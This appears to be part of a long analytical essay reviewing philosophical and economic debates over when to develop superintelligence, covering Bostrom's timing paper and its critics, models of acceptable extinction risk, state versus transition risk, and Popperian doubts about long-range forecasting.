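Bostrom said he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated morality. He thinks philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies, as he had done for the impersonal view in earlier papers. Habryka accepted that such work can be worthwhile but complained that Bostrom often doesn't say he is considering only one part. For instance, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that he means for someone who cares only about present people.

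#### Superintelligence may not deliver long lives for everyone

Other objections concern the life expectancy of 1,400 years. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires received the life-extending treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000. Bostrom's result therefore depends on the political assumption that nearly everyone would get the treatment, as well as on a medical assumption.

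Another worry was that a small group might use an obedient superintelligence to hold everyone else in permanent servitude. The model includes death and a long, good life as possible outcomes, but not a life worse than death. Adding even a small chance of such a life could reverse the result for some people.

Bostrom called the choice of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrary and said he had included the 97% figure to correct people who assumed any AI risk must shorten life expectancy. He did not mean that a 97% risk was acceptable. He added that his fuller models would not always favour an immediate launch even if successful AI let people live for a billion years, because discounting and risk aversion limit the value of such a long life.

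Commenters also asked whether medicine could extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom's tables suggest that this would matter. In a scenario where the system already exists and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If medical advances had lowered the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 with a lower discount rate. One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are. Bostrom answered that progress has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to pause late, though it is equally a reason to develop medical AI first.

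#### Nobody has asked the patient

A failed operation kills only the patient, who could have refused it, but a failed launch would also kill people who had never agreed to it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction by 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, though researchers could ask people directly.

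Häggström also faults Bostrom for publishing this analysis before the one that includes future people. He fears that policymakers will remember the case for speed and forget the conditions, and that Bostrom can then disown their conclusions by pointing to his disclaimers. Bostrom conceded on LessWrong that people might misuse the paper in this way. On who should decide, he said that his analysis could inform whoever made the choice, just as a doctor's estimates can inform a patient.

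#### Support from Matthew Barnett

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* got its strongest support in discussion from Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. He argued that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical progress, and that the AI safety community avoids facing this. He also rejects giving each potential future person significant weight. He said that there are more than 10²³ of them, so the interests of everyone now alive would count for almost nothing.

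His objection is strong against the *Astronomical Waste* argument, which implies that we should let eight billion people die without treatment if doing so reduces extinction risk by a tiny amount. It is weaker against people who give the future only some weight. The commenter who accepted a one-tenth cut in life expectancy left the present generation with about 1,000 years each and still arrived at a wait of 11 years.

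Another commenter objected to the word "harm", arguing that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has not harmed anyone. Barnett replied that a government that stops researchers by force is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. The comparison fits a ban on a treatment that doctors know to be safe. If the surgeon's next operation might kill everyone in the hospital, stopping it could be justified, depending on the odds. Barnett says his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

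## Setting an acceptable level of extinction risk

Economists have tried to work out what chance of extinction from AI a society should accept in return for faster growth. Bostrom mostly measures the benefits of AI in years of life, but these economists also count income. Their answers range from well below 1% to more than 90%, mainly because they make different assumptions about the value of extra wealth and extra years of life.

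### How much extra income is worth

An extra $1,000 makes more difference to someone who lives on $10,000 a year than to someone who lives on $100,000. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility means well-being. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma), measures how fast the benefit shrinks as consumption rises. When a person's consumption doubles, the benefit of one more dollar falls to half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

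γ also describes attitudes to gambles. Suppose a coin toss would double someone's income on heads. They would accept losing up to half their income on tails if their γ were 1, and up to a third if it were 2.

If γ is 1, well-being rises without limit as consumption grows, but more and more slowly. If γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. The table shows how good a year of life is at different levels of consumption, if a year at today's American average scores 6.

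| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's American average | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.0 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better, so it could not justify a large risk of death.

Estimates of γ fall on both sides of the values that matter. *Relative Risk Aversion*, by Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, combined 1,021 estimates from 92 studies, corrected for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates, and found an average of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. The studies inferred γ from people's spending and the returns on their savings, not from their attitudes to gambles with lives.

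### When to switch AI off

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. The society should keep going until

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is now about 6.

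Suppose AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, another year of using AI adds 10% to consumption and brings an expected loss equal to 6% of consumption, so it is worthwhile. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, and life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. When v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches 10, the expected loss equals the gain and the society should stop using AI.

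Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's. When γ is 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's. When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the society should stop at once, whatever its γ. The cutoff is about 1.7% a year. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures as illustrations, and nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to tell them apart. Yet with a γ of 1, the optimal period of use is 40 years at 1% and zero at 2%.

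Rich and poor people would also choose differently. With a γ of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone who consumes half the American average would want to use AI for about 11 years, while someone who consumes twice the average would want to stop immediately. This assumes that AI raises everyone's income at the same rate. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers households that cannot buy shares in the AI companies that gain most. These households may want to block AI even when the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, because nothing guarantees that the winners will pay.

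The rule also leaves out growth that would happen without AI. If incomes would rise by 2% a year anyway and people discount future well-being at 1% a year, the optimal time to use the AI when γ is 1 falls from 40 years to 20. At a discount rate of 0.5%, the society should not use the AI at all, because extinction would destroy a future that was already improving.

### A single gamble

In a second model by Jones, society either adopts AI permanently or never uses it. Adoption carries a single, immediate chance of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes unlimited at once, which is called a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

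| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If γ is exactly 1, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. If γ is 2 or more, longer lives matter far more than wealth, because extra consumption soon brings people close to the ceiling on well-being, while an extra year of life is as good as the years before it. Death rates and extinction risk both affect how many years people can expect to live, so a lower death rate can directly offset a higher risk of extinction.

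At a γ of 2, the lower death rate accounts for most of the rise in acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. The model discounts the future at 1% a year and subtracts another 1% for deaths, so future years lose value at 2% a year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A 25% chance of losing that more valuable future would cancel the gain. Faster growth accounts for the rest of the rise.

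Doubling life expectancy is a lot to expect of AI. If AI reduced the death rate by only a tenth, the highest acceptable risk would be about 10%. At the other extreme, Bostrom's limit of 97% assumes that people would live for 1,400 years.

These limits, like Bostrom's, apply only to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring 10% growth, and the risk is 3%. Adopting AI is then better than rejecting it, but waiting a year is better still if safety work in that year lowers the risk to 2.86% or less. If AI would also halve the death rate, waiting would mean more deaths, so the risk would have to fall to 2.4% or less to justify the wait.

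### Giving more weight to the future

Jones finds that a lower discount rate can justify taking more risk, although longtermists might expect it always to favour caution. When AI brings unlimited consumption and γ is 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

In the first case, society would risk a very long future to become rich sooner. In the second, fewer people die each year while the birth rate stays the same, so the population grows faster forever. The model adds up everyone's well-being, and at the lower discount rate the future with AI is worth about 11 times as much as the future without it, so a ten-in-eleven chance of losing everything would be an even trade. The argument also works without permanent population growth. If the same number of people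 were born every year and AI doubled their life expectancy, twice as many people would be alive at any time, and a risk of up to 50% could be acceptable.

Both examples assume that medicine would never achieve the same improvement without AI. If it achieved that improvement a century later, the 91% limit would fall to about 39%. The remaining benefit comes from a century of faster population growth, which would leave the population permanently 65% larger. If limited space or resources eventually held the population to the same size with or without AI, that benefit would disappear. A longtermist who expects progress to continue without AI therefore has much less reason to accept a large risk.

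### Why another model accepts only 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their baseline, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, γ is 1.5, and the discount rate is 3%. They conclude that society should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, AI would be worth having only if humanity survived at least another 196 years.

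Most of their assumptions are more favourable to AI than those behind the 4.9% limit. Putting them into Jones's equation one at a time shows where the gap arises.

| Assumption changed | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None (Jones, 10% growth, γ = 2) | 4.9% |
| γ is 1.5 | 10.3% |
| Growth is 30% with AI and 1.75% without | 14.9% |
| Future years lose value at 3% a year instead of 2% | 15.8% |
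| A year of life is worth 430 years of consumption instead of 6 | 0.28% |

The last change accounts for the whole difference. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value to a person who consumes only a bare minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, the minimum would be one dollar a year. At average American consumption, a year of life would be worth about $17 million, more than the roughly $10 million that American regulators use for all of a person's remaining years. If people consumed only 100 times the minimum, a year of life would be worth 18 years of consumption and the limit would be 6.2%.

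The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence of what people would accept. It is also very sensitive to γ, since the limit in the same model is 45% if γ is 1. Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept a higher immediate risk, but their results show this mostly when γ is 1. When γ is 1.5, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% reduces the limit from 0.28% to 0.08%.

### Spending, ceilings and races

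Their broader conclusion, that the world spends far too little on making AI safe, doesn't depend on the 0.28%. Jones reaches the same conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), using ordinary values for a life and giving no weight to future generations. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%.

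In his baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which safety work could remove, and that spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. On these figures, a country should spend 15.8% of its output each year on reducing the risk, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Little spending is worthwhile if the risk is low and the money achieves almost nothing. Someone willing to accept a large risk for AI's benefits may still have good reason to spend a great deal on reducing it.

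Some proposals would set a ceiling on risk directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that governments could limit the existential risk from each leading company to 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit for 30 months would create a total risk of 26%, more than five times the 4.9% that Jones's model allows for growth alone.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a company could stay below a similar ceiling without reaching any stage of development more than a year late. In the main scenario, the final AI system's risk would be 57 times the ceiling without new safety research, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If they used all the company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, or up to 30 with the permitted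 delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet both limits.

If research were somewhat more productive than that minimum, the company could meet both by doing safety work first and then developing AI at the original pace. The chance of permanently losing control of AI would be 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan bases these figures on the AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

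Companies may not stop at the level of risk that is best for society. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) argue that once the market is large enough, companies race to build human-level AI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. The limit a careful government would choose therefore doesn't predict how much risk competing companies will take.

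### Is extinction worse than the same number of deaths?

Jones points out that his calculations treat a 10% chance of human extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. For a selfish individual, both mean a 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, and Growiec and Prettner (2025) give one reason in *The Paradox of Doom*. A family or nation can survive its members' deaths by having children, but after extinction nobody is left to have them. In their model, a family line whose births balance its deaths discounts the future only for the risk of extinction.

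They also argue that recognising this risk makes people less patient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. That effect may be real, but a greater risk also gives people more to gain from prevention. In Jones's spending model, where the risk comes only once, doubling it from 0.5% to 1% nearly doubles the amount worth spending.

The single-gamble model is easy to adjust for the judgement that extinction is worse than it assumes. If extinction is ten times as bad, the highest acceptable risk is a tenth as high, so 4.9% becomes 0.49% and 29% becomes 2.9%. Extinction would have to be about 57 times as bad to reduce the 15.8% in the comparison above to 0.28%. Some longtermists would think 57 is far too low, while someone who cares only about people now alive might reject any multiple above one.

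Models like these can show whether a person's views are consistent. Someone who has a γ of 2, accepts American regulators' value of life and expects AI to bring wealth but no medical progress cannot consistently accept a 10% risk of extinction. Someone who expects AI to double life expectancy can accept that risk consistently, unless they also think extinction is several times worse than the same number of separate deaths. The models cannot determine whether the risk is 1% or 10%, or whether AI would double life expectancy.

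## Checking whether slower is safer

Economists who calculate how much AI risk is acceptable usually assume that a society that declines AI faces no other danger of extinction. Critics of caution reject that assumption. If nuclear weapons and engineered viruses could already end civilisation, a society that stops developing technology stays exposed to them, and a slowdown may raise the total risk. Several longtermists accept this in principle but disagree with accelerationists about how large the effect is and whether it applies to AI.

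### Dangers of waiting and dangers of moving

A state risk is a danger that lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition. Nuclear war is an example, because it could happen in any year that countries keep large arsenals. A transition risk is a one-time danger that comes with introducing a new technology, such as the chance that the first superintelligent AI escapes control. Faster progress can shorten the world's exposure to a state risk, but it doesn't avoid a transition risk and may increase it by leaving developers less time to prepare.

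Researchers add up such dangers with a hazard rate, the yearly probability of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The sum of the yearly rates is the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of survival is e⁻ᴴ. Suppose the world needs 100 years to develop protection against its present weapons, and the hazard until then is 0.2% a year. H is then 0.2, and the chance of survival is 82%. If progress were twice as fast, the danger would last 50 years and the chance of survival would be 90%. If progress stopped, the danger would never end, and the chance of surviving for 1,000 years would be 14%.

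William MacAskill makes the same point in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if they stay still and will be safe only at the top. He thinks progress could stall because new ideas are getting harder to find and populations may shrink. The comparison assumes the cliff has a top. If each new technology brings greater dangers than the last, faster progress doesn't lead to safety.

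### Why risk might rise and then fall

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment fund, tried in 2020 to explain why the danger might eventually pass. In his model, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises it, inventors can work on either ordinary technology or safety technology, and a larger economy carries a greater yearly risk. People care more about safety as they become richer, so inventors gradually switch to it. Faster growth raises the risk at first but makes the switch happen sooner. Aschenbrenner concluded that even a short stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects. He allowed that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly yields less and less.

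The philosopher David Thorstad considers this the best argument that the present danger is temporary, according to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*. But he objects that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas the worst risks probably come from technology itself. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) meets this objection with a later model in which risk depends directly on technology.

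Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that there is no safety policy. The world passes through each level of technology once, so doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level and therefore the total risk there. Faster progress improves the chance of long-term survival if later levels become safe quickly enough. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to face the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

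Their next step is to explain why later levels might be safer. They use the equation

hazard = k × Aᵅ × xᵝ

Here k is a constant, and A is the level of technology, measured by how much society could consume if it gave up nothing for safety. The share it actually consumes is x. The exponents α and β determine how strongly technology and consumption affect the hazard. In the paper's main example, α is 1 and β is 2.

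Suppose technology doubles. If people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles too. If they keep their old standard of living and devote the whole gain to safety, the share they consume, x, falls to a half and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was. A richer society can therefore make itself safer without becoming poorer. It also has more reason to do so, because extra consumption matters less and it has more to lose. Expecting faster growth can make people more careful even before they are rich, because it makes the future more valuable.

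In a simulation where technology grows by 2% a year, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. The hazard starts at 0.1% today and rises for about 25 years. It then falls, eventually by 0.4% a year, while consumption keeps growing by 0.8% a year. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Pollution in many countries followed a similar path, rising as they industrialised and falling once they could afford to clean up.

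The result holds only if γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, is above 1. At 1 or below, people never give up enough consumption for the hazard to fall as fast as survival requires. The simulation uses 1.5. Elminejad and colleagues find an average of 1 for studies in economics, exactly at the threshold, and averages well above it for studies in finance.

Even when the argument works, the benefit of speed may be small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in all technologies would raise the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. If the leap also added a one-time risk of just over 1%, the benefit would disappear. An accelerationist who uses this simulation to argue for faster AI must therefore show that haste would add less risk from AI than that.

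### When faster progress is more dangerous

The argument applies when everything speeds up at once, including vaccines, safety research and governments' ability to respond. Speeding up only the dangerous technologies can increase the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective institutions improve on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology, and reduce the hazard in proportion to the square of time. The chance of long-term survival is 14% if the danger from technology grows with the square root of time, but zero if it grows with time to the power of 1.5.

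They also assume in most of their analysis that governments weigh safety against consumption correctly, but they cite work suggesting that actual policy is far from this ideal. They warn that their paper does not argue against regulating risky technologies, because in their model growth makes the world safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They say Andreessen's manifesto might be read as opposing any sacrifice of consumption for safety.

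Other techno-optimists have drawn stronger conclusions. In *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please!, James Pethokoukis discusses the paper and concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The paper doesn't establish this, because people could still advance vaccines, clean energy and other protective technologies even if AI alone slowed down.

Transition risk creates a further exception. Doubling the speed of progress halves the years it takes to introduce a set of inventions, but it may more than double the yearly hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with an exponent ζ (zeta). When speed doubles, the yearly transition hazard is multiplied by 2^ζ.

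- If ζ is below 1, faster progress reduces the total transition risk.
- If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total.
- If ζ is above 1, faster progress increases the total.

Careful policy can raise this threshold. With a γ of 1.5 and a β of 2, a brief acceleration reduces risk as long as ζ is below 5 and society has already begun to give up consumption for safety. This works best when one safety measure protects against several experiments. Testing wastewater for new pathogens costs the same however many laboratories might release one, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model exaggerates the savings from shared measures.

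A revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety. Passages reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article on a business site, qualify this. If danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, growth can be too fast as well as too slow, though the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM nevertheless advises executives that risk "is outrun", which is poor advice for anyone already moving faster than the safest rate.

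The earlier example can show how such a rate arises. Suppose the world must introduce five risky inventions during its dangerous century, and each adds a one-time hazard of 0.05 at normal speed. Each doubling of speed multiplies that hazard by 1.6, because developers have less time to test the inventions.

| Speed | Duration | Background hazard | Hazard from five inventions | Chance of survival |
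|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 years | 0.40 | 0.16 | 57% |
| Normal | 100 years | 0.20 | 0.25 | 64% |
| Double | 50 years | 0.10 | 0.40 | 61% |
| Four times | 25 years | 0.05 | 0.64 | 50% |

Normal speed is safer than double speed, and half speed is the least safe of the three. The safest pace is about 10% faster than normal. If doubling the speed raised the hazard of each invention to 0.07 instead of 0.08, normal and double speed would be equally safe. A small difference in how much haste raises the hazard can therefore change which of the two is safer.

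Whether stopping is safer also depends on the time horizon. A world that stopped before the first invention would be more likely to survive the next 225 years than one that carried on at normal speed. After that, the unending background risk would outweigh the dangers it had avoided. If the background risk were 0.003% a year instead of 0.2%, stopping would be safer for more than 8,000 years. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* described this kind of case, suggesting that growth may not be safer if risk is low today and would peak very high with AI.

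### Bringing the end forward

Speed could also fail to help because humanity will not last forever. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the value of moving all progress, moral and political as well as technical, a year ahead of schedule depends on what ends humanity. The usual answer, that everyone afterwards enjoys a better life than they otherwise would have, leaves this out.

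Suppose the quality of life is 100 this year, rises by 1 a year, and reaches 199 in humanity's hundredth and final year. Advancing progress by a year means skipping the year at 100. If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, people gain a final year at 200, so the total rises by 100. If humanity will instead destroy itself with an invention that it makes at a certain stage of progress, the invention arrives a year earlier, and people lose the year at 100 without gaining another. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

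The historical record of technology cannot settle which case applies. It may show that progress has made lives better, but not whether progress also brings extinction closer. Discounting can hide the problem, since an impatient society may prefer good things sooner even if it gets fewer of them in total. Protection from natural disasters adds only a little to the case for progress, because nature poses little danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

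Ord's argument is compatible with their models. When a transition risk is the same at any speed, acceleration doesn't change the chance of extinction, but any extinction would come sooner, as in his second case. When the main danger is a state risk that progress will eliminate, acceleration can lengthen humanity's future. Ord doesn't say which is more likely. He concludes only that nobody can show that speeding up all progress is good without some view of how humanity is likely to end. He doesn't claim that progress is bad or dispute that it may be better than permanent stagnation.

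### A year's delay of superintelligence

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) applied the distinction between state and transition risk to superintelligence. He assumed that a system launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Both numbers are his own guesses, which he calls very uncertain.

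To estimate the risk added by waiting, McAleese used Ord's estimates of other dangers. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, the same from climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks together. McAleese added other environmental damage and natural pandemics, for a total state risk of about 0.003% a year. On his assumptions, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

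McAleese also considered other transition risks, such as engineered pandemics, which might together total about 8% this century. A safe superintelligence could help people avoid these dangers if it arrived first, so he thought that a high or rising risk from them might justify speeding AI up. Spread evenly over the century, however, 8% is only about 0.08 percentage points a year. Delay would still reduce the total risk if a year of safety research lowered AI risk by even a tenth as much as he assumed.

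The comparison depends on his assumption that a safe superintelligence would eliminate every other existential danger. If it left nuclear weapons in place, the background risk would continue after launch, so launching sooner would do little to reduce it. Advanced AI might also create new state risks. Pethokoukis reports that Aschenbrenner himself worries that superintelligence could make new weapons of mass destruction cheap and widely available.

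If AI would remove the background risk, waiting forever makes no sense. The blog post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* explains that a constant background risk guarantees eventual extinction, so at some point even a very dangerous launch becomes the better gamble. The best moment comes when the risk from AI has fallen to

b/(b + r)

where b is the yearly background risk and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk from AI. The table uses an initial AI risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, as in one of the examples based on Bostrom's model. It counts only humanity's chance of survival, not the people who would die of disease while waiting.

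| Yearly background risk | AI risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003%, McAleese's figure | 0.03% | 62 years |
| 0.1%, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |

If nothing else threatened humanity, the best wait would be about 160 years. Other dangers shorten it, but a long delay can still be best even with a background risk of 1% a year. These results depend on safety work continuing to succeed at the same rate for decades. If it reduced the AI risk by only 1% a year and the background risk were also 1%, an immediate launch would be best.

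Existing AI systems can also create state risk. Gan models an 18-month period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In this model, a powerful system is dangerous for as long as it runs, and building a stronger one adds a one-time danger. Slower development prolongs the first danger and does not by itself reduce the second, so a pause is worthwhile only if researchers learn enough in the meantime to offset the added risk.

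In Gan's scenario, pausing for a month at the beginning while safety research continues at its usual rate would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Because the first system poses little danger during the pause, this would help even if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive as he assumes. After about 16 months, the same pause would increase the risk, because the existing system would already be dangerous and new knowledge would have little danger left to prevent.

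Gan's calculations also bear on Bostrom's advice to pause late, when researchers have stronger systems to study. A year's pause that moved computing power from development to safety research would normally work best at the start, cutting the chance of catastrophe to 15%. But if research became three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the earlier knowledge lost its value, the best time to pause would be the ninth month. Pausing then would leave a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

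### Which facts decide the matter

For AI, the answer depends mostly on how much a year of delay would reduce the danger of the transition. McAleese's estimates of other transition risks and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's estimate of present hazard both imply that each year of waiting lowers the chance of survival by roughly 0.1 percentage points. If a year of research would lower the risk from AI by half a percentage point, slower is safer even though the world already holds dangerous technologies. But a pause could add risk without any benefit if it also stopped safety research, gave careless developers the lead, or let computing power build up for a sudden jump. An advocate of speed who accepts that AI carries a serious transition risk has to show that delay would do almost nothing to reduce it, or that other dangers are far greater than these estimates suggest.

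For most other technologies, the transition risk of extinction is close to zero, and the main question is how they affect existing dangers. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes the choice between speed and caution as a trade-off between risks, and the better option may differ from case to case. Cheap clean energy and better detection of new diseases reduce existing dangers, so delaying them makes the world less safe as well as poorer. A machine that let anyone manufacture a deadly virus would create a new state risk, and slowing its spread until defences were ready would be safer even if every test went well.

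## Asking whether the far future can be forecast at all

McAleese's 50% chance of an AI catastrophe and Bostrom's lifespans of 1,400 years both depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. Followers of Karl Popper doubt that anyone can forecast such discoveries, and think that putting a number on a guess only hides how little anyone knows. If they are right, part of the longtermist case for caution fails, along with many promises about what faster progress would bring.

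### Popper's argument

Popper was a fallibilist: he thought that any belief might be mistaken and that no method could guarantee the truth. In his view, people learn by proposing ideas and then looking for errors in them. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the belief that history follows laws which reveal where it is heading. Marxism was one of his main targets. His argument has three steps:

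1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A scientist who could say today exactly what she will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Vaden Masrani, a graduate student in machine learning when he published *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* in 2020, gives the example of someone living in the year 1200. That person could not have conceived of the internet, and so could not even have judged its invention unlikely.

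Popper also gave a more formal version of the argument, which he credited partly to a conversation with the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He considered a machine that always predicts correctly but takes time to produce its answers. To predict its own state at noon tomorrow, the machine would have to work out everything it will compute before noon, and Popper argued that it could not finish in time. A second machine might predict the first one, but not itself. A society trying to predict its own discoveries is in the same position, since no one outside it can make the prediction.

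Popper accepted conditional social forecasts, such as an economist's prediction that a price cap will cause a shortage. Some long-range predictions also work because human knowledge hardly affects the outcome. For example, astronomers can be confident that the Sun will still be shining in 1,000 years.

In the online discussion of Masrani's essay, Max Daniel pointed out that climate policy also depends on future knowledge. The damage from warming by 2100 will depend on progress in batteries, carbon capture and ways of adapting to heat, yet few people conclude that planning is pointless. Planners compare what would probably happen under different policies and revise their estimates as they learn. Longtermists can say that they do the same. Unlike Popper's historicists, they assign probabilities to several possible futures rather than deriving a single one from a law of history.

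### Present evils and distant ideals

Popper drew a political lesson from the limits of foresight. In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture, he advised reformers to attack poverty, disease and illiteracy directly, for example with a minimum income, hospitals and schools. People can see these evils and agree fairly easily on which are the worst, but they agree much less about what an ideal society would look like. He warned against asking people to suffer for a distant ideal, and insisted that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations".

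A slowdown that delays medical treatments for the benefit of trillions of unborn people seems to be just what Popper was warning against. But as MichaelA (2021) observes in *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, the warning is mostly about duty, not prediction. Someone could forecast the future perfectly and still think it wrong to sacrifice the present. Popper also said that nobody should balance one person's misery against another's happiness. Taken strictly, that rule would make it hard to set priorities even among present-day charities.

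Ben Chugg (2020) argues in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* that progress depends on trying solutions, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Nobody before the industrial revolution foresaw the need for an eight-hour working day, and nobody 1,000 years ago could have foreseen factory farming. Reformers dealt with such problems as they arose. Chugg argues that people who judge their actions mainly by effects a thousand years away cannot learn from their mistakes, because they will never find out whether they were right.

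Chugg was responding to an early draft in which Greaves and MacAskill wrote that one could often "simply ignore" the effects of an action over the first 100 or even 1,000 years. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who is sympathetic to longtermism, replied that near-term effects matter a great deal as means to long-term ones. Most longtermist projects address something that could happen soon, such as a pandemic or a war. Still, he agreed that work on hard-to-imagine futures may achieve nothing for lack of feedback, and that people develop better judgement by working on problems where they can see the results of their work.

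The history of economic planning supports Chugg's worry. Several large twentieth-century projects destroyed communities and livelihoods for the sake of long-term growth that never came. A proposal to slow a technology runs less of this risk if it includes results that people can check within a few years, such as how many safety problems researchers have solved.

### Deutsch on prophecy and precaution

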